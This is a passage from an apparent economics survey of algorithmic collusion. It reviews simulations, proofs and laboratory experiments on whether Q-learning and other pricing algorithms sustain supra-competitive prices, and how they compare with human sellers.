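
A firm can use an algorithm other than Q-learning, and the first alternative that den Boer and colleagues tried outperformed it. They argue that researchers have been checking the wrong kind of equilibrium. The 2020 study tests whether each trained program's strategy is a best reply to the other's. But a firm has to choose its algorithm before training, and what the algorithm earns while learning counts too. Den Boer and colleagues find that Q-learning is far from equilibrium when judged as a choice of algorithm on those terms.

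This casts doubt on whether both firms would choose Q-learning, but it is weaker evidence about the prices they would set with a better algorithm. According to den Boer and colleagues' summary, the sophisticated algorithms that Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov tested tended to defect to competitive prices. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (Conjeaud, 2026) cites simulations with the opposite result. In these simulations, a memoryless Q-learning program competed with particle swarm optimisation, a method that improves a population of candidate solutions by trial, and both set prices above the competitive level.

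Grondin and colleagues built a stronger challenger with deep Q-learning and tested it against an ordinary Q-learning program whose strategy stayed fixed after training. The challenger began with up to 4,000 observations of past prices and also kept the latest 400, relying more on the recent ones whenever its profits fell. It quickly learned to exploit the ordinary program. When the researchers temporarily forced the ordinary program's price down to just above the competitive level, the challenger immediately lowered its own.

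The newcomer could also reach high prices that benefited both firms when the researchers gave the rival's market share a positive weight in the newcomer's reward. This programmed the newcomer to help its rival, so the outcome is not emergent collusion. It does show how easily a designer could produce high prices without any agreement with the rival firm.

Mixing algorithms may matter beyond Q-learning. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Tsoukalas (2026) describes collusion between language-model agents as fragile when the agents differ.

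### Trained programs that meet a new rival

If firms train their pricing programs before using them, each program will meet a rival it has never played against. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, tested this situation by pairing agents that were not trained together, a method called cross-play.

The researchers used the 2020 learning rate and exploration schedule, with 20 prices instead of 15, and trained 250 pairs of programs at each of eight cost levels between 1 and 1.7. Both firms in a training pair had the same cost. Product quality rose in step with cost, so the competitive and monopoly profits were the same at every level and only the corresponding prices changed. The researchers then froze the strategies and matched programs from different pairs, starting each match from randomly chosen prices.

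In training, the results were much like those of the 2020 study. The collusion index, the average of the two firms' profit gains, was between 0.70 and 0.87 depending on cost. When the researchers forced a program to cut its price, the rival punished it, and prices then gradually recovered. These results also answer the previous section's objection that the high profits come from a price grid mostly above the competitive level. All the firms used the same grid, so most of its prices were below the competitive level for a high-cost firm. High-cost pairs still had an index of at least 0.70, even though pricing at random from this grid earned them less than competition.

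When the programs met new rivals with the same costs, the index fell to about zero on average. Their strategies were frozen and never returned to collusion, even when given more time. Against new rivals with different costs, the index was 72 percent lower on average than in training. Oddly, collusion broke down most completely when the new rival's costs were the same or nearly the same. The index was higher in the other matches mainly because the firm with lower costs made large profits, which does not show that some collusion survived.

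Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, because each program had learned a strategy too specific to its training partner. Two pairs can settle on the same high price and still respond differently to every other combination of prices. The researchers took two such pairs, swapped their partners, and traced where each possible starting point would lead. The new pairs could reach several different outcomes, but never the high price all the programs had charged in training.

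In a similar test in the 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues rematched their trained programs and switched off exploration, but let the programs continue to learn. The profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Eschenbaum and colleagues also found that further learning restored a high index, even when the new rival had different costs.

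An unfamiliar rival therefore ends collusion among programs that have stopped learning, but only interrupts it among programs that keep learning. How long the interruption lasts depends on how often the programs set prices. At one price an hour, 100,000 periods take more than 11 years, which is why Eschenbaum and colleagues consider relearning infeasible in practice. At one price a second, the same number of periods would take about a day.

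Eschenbaum and colleagues also looked for a way to make collusion survive a change of rival. They hid the rival's price, so each program saw only its own last price. This left the programs with far fewer possible strategies, and the prices they reached in training carried over almost unchanged to new rivals. At the higher cost levels, those prices were well above the competitive level. The researchers conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate the design of their algorithms.

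This result is not "robust collusion" under the definition that economists use for the other experiments, because a program that cannot see its rival's price cannot punish a price cut. The high prices carry over because the programs do not react to their rivals. As further evidence, profits fell when the researchers let these programs keep learning against their new rivals, as one would expect if the programs were starting to find a gain they had missed.

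### Whether firms would choose collusive settings

The experiments above take each program's settings as given. A firm would presumably choose the settings that earn it the most against those its rivals use. Two studies model this choice and seem to reach conflicting results.

In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers each choose a learning rate, a constant rate of exploration and a discount factor for a Q-learning program. The two programs then play 40,000 rounds, and each designer's payoff is their program's average profit over all the rounds, including those spent learning. Each setting has ten possible values, which gives 1,000 programs and a million pairs. The researchers simulated each pair 40 times.

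Carissimo and colleagues found a single equilibrium, in which neither designer could gain by changing only their own settings. Both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices are erratic, and profits are only slightly above the competitive level. The pairs of settings with the highest profits are very unequal and are not equilibria. The researchers conclude that strongly collusive pricing requires coordination between the designers, which they regard as explicit collusion.

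The equilibrium settings leave little scope for punishment. The programs price at random in more than a quarter of periods and give little weight to future profit. The available prices are the whole numbers from 0 to 6, production costs nothing, and the cheaper firm makes every sale. If both firms charge 2, the threat of a permanent drop to 1 deters undercutting only at a discount factor of at least 0.4. Collusion also has limited room to raise profits. Each firm earns 56 percent of its monopoly profit when both charge 1, which is already a competitive outcome because undercutting would mean charging 0.

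The conclusion about explicit collusion goes further than the simulations justify. The designers could choose only constant exploration rates, so the study does not test whether they would prefer the fading exploration used in 2020, which Carissimo and colleagues nevertheless call suboptimal. Even without an agreement, firms could also end up with settings that are not best responses, for instance by keeping the defaults of the same software.

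The result depends heavily on counting the payoffs lost while the programs learn. In an appendix, Carissimo and colleagues recalculated the payoffs from the programs' final strategies alone. The equilibrium discount factor rose to 0.99 and the exploration rate to 0.44, because exploration during learning no longer reduced the designers' payoffs.

Conjeaud's model leaves out that cost. Two players choose only how much their memoryless Q-learning programs explore, again at a constant rate, and they care about average profit in the very long run. For a class of games that includes price competition between differentiated products, Conjeaud proves that both players earn more than the competitive payoff in every equilibrium where neither randomises their choice.

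The proof depends on the option of not exploring at all:

- Suppose one program never explores and its rival does. Sooner or later the rival charges the competitive price for long enough to drag down the first program's estimates of all its higher prices. From then on, the first program always charges the competitive price.
- The rival learns that the competitive price is its best reply, but it still tries other prices at random. Each trial costs the rival money and raises the first program's profit. The program that never explores therefore earns more than the competitive payoff.
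- If neither program explores, some random starting values lock both of them into high prices. Conjeaud shows that their expected payoff is also above the competitive level.

A player who expected only the competitive payoff against an exploring rival could do better by turning off exploration, so that outcome cannot be an equilibrium. The theorem does not establish how much more than the competitive payoff the players earn.

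Conjeaud simulated 1,600 pairs of exploration rates in a market close to the 2020 baseline and found two equilibria, one with no exploration and one in which both players explore more than would maximise their joint profit. Simulations of the prisoner's dilemma suggest that players explore this much because a program that explores more discovers sooner that defection pays, and can take advantage of its rival until the rival discovers it too. Both players therefore have a reason to increase exploration, which shortens the periods of cooperation. The increase is limited because cooperation never starts if a player explores too much.

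The main differences between the two models are:

| | Carissimo and colleagues | Conjeaud |
|---|---|---|
| Settings the designers choose | Learning rate, exploration and discount factor | Exploration only |
| What each program remembers | The rival's last price | Nothing |
| Profits that count | All 40,000 rounds, including learning | The long-run average |
| Outcome in equilibrium | Slightly above competition | Above competition, but below the best joint profit |

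The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions. Carissimo and colleagues found no equilibrium with perfectly competitive prices, which is consistent with Conjeaud's theorem. They call prices slightly above the competitive level competitive, while Conjeaud calls any price above that level collusive. Conjeaud's programs have no memory and cannot punish, so even their highest prices are not collusion in Harrington's sense. Both models suggest that firms acting independently would choose settings less favourable to high prices than the settings that would be best for them jointly. Neither model includes the patient programs with fading exploration that produced the 2020 results, and neither lets a firm switch to a different algorithm.

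The choice of settings also affects how payoffs change as more firms compete. Conjeaud extended the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. When every program kept a fixed, low rate of exploration, average payoffs declined as the group grew but stayed fairly high. When the players chose their own rates, payoffs were much lower, because each player's extra exploration does less harm to cooperation in a large group and so reduces that player's own payoff less. Simulations that fix the settings in advance may therefore overstate how well high prices survive in markets with many firms.

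## Mathematical analysis of how the learners reach high prices

Simulations show which prices programs reach but rarely isolate the cause, because changing one setting tends to change others. Proofs can separate the causes, but only for simpler learners. In several proofs, high prices arise because two programs that learn at the same time can end up experimenting together, which leads each to misestimate the value of its own options.

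### Correlated experimenting

The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest game that shows the problem. Cooperating stands for charging a high price and defecting for undercutting. An agent's payoffs are:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the rival does. But an agent that does not see the rival's choice can only average what each of its own actions has earned. Suppose that, whichever action the agent takes, the rival takes the same one with probability $r$. Cooperation then appears to earn

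$$2r+0(1-r)=2r,$$

and defection appears to earn

$$1r+3(1-r)=3-2r.$$

Cooperation looks better once $2r>3-2r$, which means $r>3/4$.

If the two agents choose independently and evenly, $r$ is 1/2, the average payoffs are 1 for cooperation and 2 for defection, and the difference between them correctly measures the gain from defecting. At $r=0.9$ the averages are 1.8 and 1.2. These are accurate records of past payoffs but a poor guide to what an agent would earn by changing its action, because most of the payoffs from cooperation come from periods when the rival also cooperated, and most of those from defection come from periods when the rival also defected.

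This leaves the question of why two programs that randomise independently would match each other so often.

### Values that change at different speeds

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) study two Q-learning programs that have no memory and explore at a constant rate $\varepsilon$. Each program keeps one value for cooperating and one for defecting. It updates only the value of the action it has just taken, so the value of the action it currently favours changes faster than the other.

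At an exploration rate of 10 percent, a program takes its favoured action in 95 percent of periods, because half of its random choices pick that action anyway. In the game above, the average payoffs are then:

| | While both favour cooperation | While both favour defection |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from cooperating | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Payoff from defecting | 2.9 | 1.1 |

Suppose both programs usually cooperate and estimate the value of cooperating at about 1.9. Their occasional defections earn about 2.9, so the estimated value of defecting rises slowly until, in one program, it exceeds that of cooperating. That program starts to defect. The other program now earns almost nothing by cooperating and soon defects as well.

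Both programs then earn about 1.1 from defecting. Cooperating would now earn only 0.1, but they try it so seldom that their estimate of its value hardly changes. Because they defect in 95 percent of periods, their estimate for defecting falls more than eight times as fast and soon becomes the lower of the two. Both programs go back to cooperating before either has learned how little it earns by cooperating alone.

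Banchio and Mantegazza call this link between the programs' estimates spontaneous coupling. To analyse it, they let the updates become ever smaller and more frequent, which turns the random learning process into differential equations. The cycles shrink until the two values are equal, and the pair then moves along the boundary between favouring cooperation and favouring defection and stops where the pushes from the two sides cancel out. For the game above, their equations imply that the programs favour cooperation 94 percent of the time at an exploration rate of 10 percent, and 83 percent at a rate of 20 percent.

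Coupling disappears when exploration reaches

$$\varepsilon^*=1-\sqrt{\frac{2-g}{g}},$$

where $g$, a number between 1 and 2, measures how much the players gain by cooperating together. The game above corresponds to $g=4/3$, so the threshold is about 29 percent. At or above it, the programs end up defecting from any starting values. Below it, the starting values decide between defection and coupling. (One passage in the paper's discussion states this condition the wrong way round, but the proposition and its proof agree with the version given here.)

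The threshold is the same condition as in the first example. When both programs favour the same action, their choices match if both take it or both depart from it, which happens with probability

$$\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^2.$$

This equals 3/4 when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.29. More exploration removes the effect because the programs' choices then match less often. At $g=1.8$ the threshold exploration rate is two thirds, far above the 10 percent or less that Banchio and Mantegazza note is usual in studies of Q-learning in games.

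Updating both values in every period also removes the effect. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating in each column of the table above, so if both values move at the same speed, the gap between them approaches 1 in favour of defection, whichever action the programs favour at the time. Banchio and Mantegazza prove more generally that a learner that updates all its actions equally fast learns to play a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. They extend the result to pricing games with no dominant price, provided that eliminating bad prices one after another leaves only competitive ones. This explains why the synchronous programs of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes ended at a competitive price.

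Coupling can also affect which keywords advertisers bid on. In a simulated market for search advertising, two advertisers' programs each chose which of three keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was always an advertiser's best choice, whatever its rival did. In 18 of 50 runs, however, both programs learned not to bid on the rival's brand name, which raised each advertiser's expected payoff from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

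The proof for the prisoner's dilemma assumes infinitely small updates, equal and constant exploration rates, and identical starting values in the two programs. With different starting values, the equations become chaotic, although numerical work suggests that the values hover around a similar point. The formula also doesn't cover unequal exploration rates, which Conjeaud studied by simulation. The programs in the 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues had memory and explored less over time. Coupling therefore explains high prices in some memoryless control experiments better than it explains the main 2020 result.

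Xu and Zhao dispute that the cycles sustain high prices, even among memoryless programs. A program abandons a favoured price only after that price's value has fallen. Each round of undercutting and recovery therefore leaves some low price with a less inflated value, which moves the programs closer to competition even if prices return to where they began. Exploration can undo this progress by raising the values of unprofitable prices again. When Xu and Zhao stopped just one of the two programs from trying unprofitable prices, their simulations reached the competitive price in a manageable time.

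The two proofs cover opposite extremes. Banchio and Mantegazza hold exploration fixed and let the size of the updates approach zero, so a program needs a great many experiments to change its estimate. Xu and Zhao instead fix the size of the updates and let exploration approach zero, so a single experiment can move a program from one resting point to another. The simulated programs lie between these extremes, and neither theorem establishes how long coupling would last in them.

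### Sellers that ignore their rivals

Programs can also match each other because their experiments are not random at all. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion*, study sellers that search for the best price as if they had no competitors. Each seller uses an upper-confidence rule, which gives every price $p$ the score

$$\bar\pi_p+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_p}},$$

where $\bar\pi_p$ is the average profit at that price so far, $n_p$ is the number of times the seller has charged it, and $t$ is the current period. The seller charges the price with the highest score. The second term is a bonus for prices it has rarely tried, and it grows slowly while a price goes unused.

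The rule chooses at random only to break ties, so two sellers with identical records otherwise make the same choice. Hansen and colleagues prove that this produces high prices when there are two possible prices and profits contain no random variation. From the third period onward, the sellers always charge the same price as each other, and the share of periods in which they charge the low price shrinks to zero.

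This can happen even after an unpromising start, as the prisoner's dilemma payoffs show. Suppose the sellers begin by choosing different prices and then swap. Each has now earned 3 from the low price and 0 from the high price, so their records are identical. Both charge the low price from period 3 to period 8 and earn 1 each time, which lowers their average payoff from that price to about 1.3. By period 9, the bonus for the neglected high price has grown enough that both try it again, and each earns 2 instead of 0 because the other has also switched. They keep charging the high price for dozens of periods, and later return to the low price only for occasional tests. Since they always test it together, neither finds out that undercutting alone would earn 3.

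Random variation in profit can break this lockstep by giving the sellers different records. Hansen and colleagues tested this in simulations with 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. Each of the 500 runs at every noise level lasted two million periods:

| Largest random change to a period's profit | Median final price | Runs in which the two prices were within 0.01 |
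|---|---|---|
| ±10 | 0.47 | 3% |
| ±5 | 0.45 | 4% |
| ±2.5 | 0.48 | 7% |
| ±1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| ±0.4 | 0.70 | 54% |
| ±0.2 | 0.74 | 64% |
| ±0.1 | 0.75 | 69% |

The noise in the top rows is very large relative to a firm's profit, which is only 0.144 per period under competition and 0.192 at the monopoly price. Learning was probably incomplete there. A single owner of both products, using the same rule at the highest noise level, reached a median price of 0.66 instead of 0.80. But incomplete learning alone would not explain the low prices. A seller choosing at random from this grid would charge 0.55 on average, and the competing sellers had moved below that, toward the competitive price.

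Hansen and colleagues give a proof only for the noiseless case with two prices and two identical upper-confidence sellers. For noisy markets, they rely on simulations and an informal argument, and they leave open how much noise is enough to restore competition. Their result also depends on how the sellers experiment. When the researchers replaced the upper-confidence rule with one that picked a random price in 1 percent of periods, median prices were 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

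That last finding seems to conflict with spontaneous coupling, which low rates of random exploration should encourage. But these sellers averaged all their past profits at each price, whereas the Q-learning programs gave recent profits a constant weight. The sellers also chose from 91 prices instead of two actions. The studies don't establish which difference matters.

### Learners with memory

The results above are for programs without memory, which can't punish, so they don't explain how programs learn to retaliate. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) analyses learners that can punish. They are actor-critic programs, like Frick's. In each state, the actor moves its policy a small step toward the action that the critic rates highest. A state can be any summary of past play that all the programs observe.

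If the critic's estimates are accurate and the steps become small, the policies approximately follow

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt}=B(\rho)-\rho,$$

where $\rho$ lists every program's action in every state and $B(\rho)$ lists the best replies to those policies. The policies stop moving when each is already a best reply to the others, which makes every resting point an equilibrium. Not every equilibrium is a place where learners will settle, however. It must also be stable, so that the policies return to it after a small disturbance.

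Suppose two firms with no memory each choose how much to produce, and a firm's best output falls by $k$ units when its rival produces one more unit. If one firm's output drifts slightly above the equilibrium and the other's slightly below, the gap between them closes when $k<1$ and widens when $k>1$. In the textbook case of linear demand and constant unit costs, $k$ is 1/2, so the competitive equilibrium is stable.

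In Possnig's analysis, the designer's choice of what the programs remember can determine whether they are able to learn the competitive outcome. If they remember only last period's market price, this depends on the one-period profit function alone. Possnig also constructs a richer kind of memory with which they never learn the competitive outcome, even in markets where they could have learned it by remembering only the last price. Under certain conditions, programs with this richer memory have a positive probability of learning a collusive equilibrium, which alternates between a state where the firms restrict output to keep the price high and a state where they punish each other by producing a lot.

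The theorem assumes away most of what makes learning difficult in practice. The critic must approach the true values faster than the policies change, even though the rivals are learning too. The step sizes must shrink at a suitable rate, and every state must keep recurring. Frick's neural networks are not guaranteed to meet these conditions. Possnig identifies where learners that do meet them could end up if they ran forever, but not how often a real program gets there or how long it takes.

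The strongest general result for Q-learning programs with memory predicts even less. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) concerns equilibria in which any player who deviates earns less. It proves that programs will probably play such an equilibrium forever if their tables start close enough to the values that support it and the learning rate is small and shrinking. If players are patient and have long enough memories, such equilibria exist for almost every division of profits that gives each player more than the minimum its rivals could force on it. The theorem therefore covers both near-competitive and near-monopoly outcomes, and which one the programs reach depends on their starting tables. The 2020 study's neutral starting tables were not close to any collusive equilibrium, and its learning rate stayed constant.

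Two narrower results concern how learners reach one equilibrium rather than another. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning can produce cooperation in that game when a program trains against itself, an extreme form of the matched training that critics of the 2020 study object to. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) studies how memory length affects which equilibrium learners select, including in markets where firms choose output. In its proof, the learners replay the game from an empty history many times while their strategies stay fixed, but competing firms cannot restart their market this way.

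### High prices with neither punishment nor error

In the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, one seller sets prices with a no-regret algorithm, which earns about as much as the best fixed price would, and the other draws its prices at random. A buyer takes the cheaper offer and pays up to 1. Production costs nothing, so competition would bring the price close to zero.

If the random prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learning seller wins the sale at price $p$ with probability $1-p$. It earns $p(1-p)$ on average, so it learns to charge about 1/2 and earns 1/4. The random seller sells whenever it draws a price below 1/2, and earns 1/8 on average. The buyer pays 3/8 on average, although neither seller has threatened the other.

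The second seller can do better with a different distribution. Suppose its price exceeds $p$ with probability $1/(ep)$ for every $p$ between $1/e\approx0.37$ and 1. The learning seller then earns $1/e$ at every price in that range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution can make a price near 1 the learner's best choice. The second seller undercuts that price most of the time and also earns about $1/e$. The buyer pays about 0.74 on average, which agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues for grids of up to 200 prices.

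If the second seller undercut in every period, the learning seller would lower its own price, because a lower price would then earn more. This reaction deters constant undercutting, although it is not a punishment.

High prices here depend on one seller committing to a pattern instead of learning. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that avoid prices with clearly worse past averages. The number of rounds in their guarantee includes a factor of $k^{3k}$ for a grid of $k$ prices, which is about $10^{78}$ when $k=20$. This number of rounds is an upper limit, so prices could become competitive sooner, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a simulation of realistic length.

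The sellers in the model also know much more than those in the 2020 market. Each sees the full distribution its rival draws prices from, so it can work out what any other price would have earned. The Q-learning programs received only the prices charged and their own profits, and both were learning at once. The theorem therefore does not explain the 2020 results.

### Whether every case is genuine or spurious

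The distinction between genuine and spurious collusion combines two questions: whether punishment supports the high prices, and whether a firm has missed a better strategy against its rival. The answers can vary independently, which gives four cases:

| | Punishment supports high prices | No punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm has missed a better strategy | Genuine collusion, as in the equilibria that Possnig describes | A learner facing a fixed random seller, as in the model of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues |
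| At least one firm has missed a better strategy | Programs that deter a single price cut but not a longer plan, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found | Spurious collusion |

Spontaneous coupling seems to belong in the bottom right. If a researcher froze one program while it favoured cooperation, the other could earn 2.9 per period by defecting, compared with 1.9 by cooperating. Cooperating is therefore a large mistake by the usual test.

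But each program's rival is also learning. Suppose one firm replaced its program with one that avoided this mistake by updating both values in every period. By the theorem on equal updating speeds, the new program would learn to defect. The rival's program would then earn almost nothing by cooperating, and would soon learn to defect too. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, correcting the error would reduce each firm's average payoff by almost half, from about 1.89 to 1.05.

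Banchio and Mantegazza argue that coupling is a form of collusion because an observer could not distinguish its outcomes from those of firms that collude while monitoring each other imperfectly. Harrington's definition excludes it, since neither program cooperates for fear of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues found spurious collusion reassuring because firms would quickly discard algorithms that optimise badly. Coupling weakens that reassurance, whether or not it counts as collusion. Better learners would lower prices in this game, but a firm that compared its profits before and after the switch would have reason to return to the flawed program.

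## Laboratory comparisons with people and data from real markets

The simulations described so far compare programs' prices with a competitive price calculated from theory. That comparison measures the harm to buyers, but not how much of it comes from using programs instead of people, because people also learn to keep prices high without communicating. Theory cannot predict what people would charge, because many different prices are consistent with it when sellers are patient. Laboratory experiments can measure what people charge in the same market.

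### Prices set by people and by programs

Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, put people and Q-learning programs in the same small market. Two or three firms sell an identical product that costs nothing to make. Each of 60 simulated buyers wants one unit and buys it from the cheapest firm if the price is no more than 4. Firms choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, and those that tie for the lowest price split the sales. Werner takes 1 as the competitive price, and 4 is the monopoly price.

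The programs had a discount factor of 0.95. For the people, each match had a 5 percent chance of ending after every round, which gives future rounds the same weight. Werner recruited 313 participants, some of whom only collected the profits that a program earned. The others played three matches against different people, lasting 25, 17 and 11 rounds. Werner also ran 10 million simulations for each market size, 1,000 at each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed.

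To choose a program for the experiments, Werner scored the trained programs on how profitable they expected to be across all states and how often they played a best reply. The programs' prices below come from 1,000 runs at the winning program's settings:

| Who sets the prices | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| People, first match | 2.14 | 1.57 |
| People, second match | 2.75 | 1.95 |
| People, third match | 2.84 | 2.40 |
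| Programs | 3.97 | 2.26 |

With two firms, the programs charged more than people did in every match, but with three they charged more only until people had gained experience. Total profit in this market is proportional to the price, so the three programs' price of 2.26 amounts to a profit gain of 0.42. People in their third match reached 0.47, and the difference is not statistically significant. If theory were the only benchmark, the programs would appear to cause substantial harm.

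Werner also checked for punishment. A price cut was unprofitable in 81 percent of the two-firm runs and 63 percent of the three-firm runs.

The programs had far more practice than the people. At the settings chosen for two firms, exploration fades so slowly that a program would still pick random prices in more than a third of rounds after 100 million rounds. The participants played 53 rounds in about half an hour. Werner found similar two-firm results at other settings and when people played six matches, but the three-firm results depended more on the settings. Across all the settings Werner tried, 53 percent of the programs in the three-firm market learned to charge the competitive price whatever happened, compared with 1 percent at the chosen settings.

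### The strategy of the best programs

The chosen program played a version of win-stay lose-shift, which was also common in den Boer and colleagues' two-price market. It charges 4 if all firms charged 4 or all charged 1 in the previous round, and otherwise charges 1. The 100 highest-scoring two-firm programs all learned exactly this strategy. With three firms, 37 percent of the top 100 learned some version of it, and most of the rest learned longer punishments that were often specific to their training partners.

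The strategy deters price cuts in one market but not in the other:

| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per round when all charge 4 | 120 | 80 |
| Profit from cutting the price to 3 | 180 | 180 |
| Profit in the round of punishment | 30 | 20 |
| Gain from the cut | 60 | 100 |
| Loss from the punishment | 90 | 60 |

With three firms, a seller can therefore exploit two such programs by alternating between charging 3 and 1. It averages 100 per round, compared with 80 for always charging 4. With two firms, the same alternation averages 105, less than the 120 from cooperating.

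### People and programs in the same market

Werner then froze the chosen program and had people compete with it. Participants knew which firms used a program but not what strategy it followed. Averaged over all three matches, the prices were:

| Market | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one program | 2.61 |
| Two programs | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one program | 1.32 |
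| One person, two programs | 2.48 |
| Three programs | 2.26 |

Replacing one of two people with a program made no significant difference to the average price, but participants' behaviour varied widely. Werner estimates that by the last match, 61 percent of the people facing a single program always cooperated with it, 29 percent used the alternating trick, and 10 percent always charged the competitive price. The trick was a mistake here because it increases earnings only against two programs. Against two programs, 48 percent of people kept cooperating, although they would have earned more by exploiting the programs.

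Prices were lowest in markets with two people and one program. After a price war, the program returns to a price of 4 once all three firms have charged 1, but it stays there only if both people raise their prices in the same round. Most pairs never did this. The evidence that the program lowered prices is fairly weak, with seven independent groups in each condition and a p-value of 0.07.

These mixed markets also test how well a trained program performs against an unfamiliar rival. The profit gain fell from 0.99 when two programs met to 0.54 when a program met a person. Eschenbaum and colleagues found a larger drop, to about zero, when they paired frozen programs that had not trained together. Werner's drop was probably smaller partly because Werner had picked a program that did well in many states, and partly because a person, unlike a frozen program, can adapt to a rival.

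### Who cooperates more in the prisoner's dilemma

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026), a Düsseldorf discussion paper that Werner co-wrote, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earn 25 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 50 and the other earns 12. The researchers tested three rewards for mutual cooperation (32, 40 and 48) and four discount factors. They ran new experiments with 240 people and took the remaining human data from earlier studies. The programs used the learning rate and amount of exploration from the 2020 simulations.

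The table gives the percentage of choices that were cooperative, with people first and programs second:

| Discount factor | Reward 32 | Reward 40 | Reward 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8 / 0 | 21 / 0 | 45 / 3 |
| 0.75 | 19 / 0 | 60 / 0.4 | 68 / 31 |
| 0.90 | 36 / 9 | 80 / 39 | 89 / 66 |
| 0.95 | 52 / 38 | 83 / 55 | 88 / 60 |

People cooperated more in all twelve versions of the game, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. They cooperated a little even in the top-left version, where no equilibrium supports cooperation.

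The ranking changed when the programs explored more. With 1,000 random visits to each table entry instead of 20, the programs' cooperation rose to slightly above people's at a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 40 or 48. At a reward of 32, where cooperation was harder to sustain, the same change cut the programs' cooperation from 38 to about 8 percent.

Exploration may also explain much of the conflict with Werner's pricing experiment. The incentive to cheat is the same in Werner's two-firm market as in the prisoner's dilemma with a reward of 40, since permanent punishment deters cheating in both at any discount factor of at least 0.40. But the programs' training was very different. By the same measure, each table entry gets roughly 100,000 random visits under Werner's chosen two-firm settings, and about 54 even under the fastest-fading exploration Werner tried.

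The human participants also had different amounts of practice. Werner's participants had three matches to learn a game with six prices, while those in the Düsseldorf sessions had up to 15 matches of a game with two actions. A human baseline therefore also depends on design choices. Neither study supports a general claim that programs collude more or less than people.

### How people and programs punish

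People and programs also punished defection differently. Kasberger and colleagues estimate that, in the four versions most favourable to cooperation, 83 to 95 percent of people's strategies were tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), grim trigger (permanent punishment) or variants of these.

The programs played some tit-for-tat but almost never grim trigger. They often learned win-stay lose-shift, as Werner's did, and a strategy the researchers call win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after both players have defected. Two programs that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. When the reward for mutual cooperation is 48, each averages 36.5 per round instead of the 48 it would earn from steady cooperation.

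The researchers explain that programs can arrive at this strategy after a period of mutual defection. If both keep defecting and earning 25, each program's estimate for defecting may gradually fall below its estimate for cooperating. If both then try cooperation at about the same time, each earns 48 and the estimate for cooperating rises. This resembles the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza analysed in memoryless programs. Sixty-four percent of programs learned this strategy when the reward was 48 and the discount factor was 0.95, which is why they cooperated less than at a discount factor of 0.90, even though they were more patient.

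These punishments depended on how the researchers matched the programs. In the main simulations, the same two programs trained together throughout, whereas people in the laboratory change partners after every match. When the researchers trained programs in groups of ten and changed their partners in the same way, win-shift lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent except at a discount factor of 0.95 with a reward of 40 or 48.

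Grim trigger was therefore nearly absent because the agents trained with a fixed partner, not because they used Q-learning. Training in groups also takes longer, which the researchers note could account for part of the change. Which kind of matching is more realistic depends on the market. A petrol station faces the same neighbours for years, while an online seller may face new rivals every month.

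### A fixed algorithm among people

Even an algorithm that does not learn can affect prices. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) studied markets of three firms, each choosing between a high and a low price. People ran all three firms in some markets, and a simple algorithm ran one of them in others. The algorithm charged the high price in the first period. In each later period, its probability of charging the high price equalled the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous period. Each of the 309 participants took part in three matches of 20 to 24 periods.

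In theory, this algorithm makes cheating slightly more attractive because it is forgiving. The discount factor needed to deter a grim-trigger player from cheating rises from 0.67 to 0.69. But the algorithm also makes the market more predictable. If each person is equally likely to try colluding or to defect throughout, a player facing two people has a one-in-four chance that both will try to collude. Replacing one of them with the algorithm raises the chance to one in two. Allowing for this uncertainty, the lowest discount factor at which trying to collude is worthwhile falls from 0.89 to 0.81.

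The results favour predictability, at least in part. The figures below are the percentage of high-price choices in periods 6 to 19 of the third match:

| What participants knew | Three people | Two people and the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| There was a 50 percent chance of an algorithm | 22 | 51 |
| Whether there was an algorithm | 28 | 38 |

The difference in the top row is statistically significant, but the one in the bottom row is not. In *Hybrid Collusion* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, Normann and Sternberg also tested markets with four firms. Over all three matches, 16.5 percent of choices were for the high price without the algorithm and 19.1 percent with it, which is not a significant difference.

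Participants tended to blame algorithms for competition. When they were unsure whether an algorithm was present, those in all-human markets put the chance that one was at 58 percent on average, compared with 46 percent among those who had faced one. The algorithm's owner earned less than the other two firms, so each firm would prefer a rival to adopt it.

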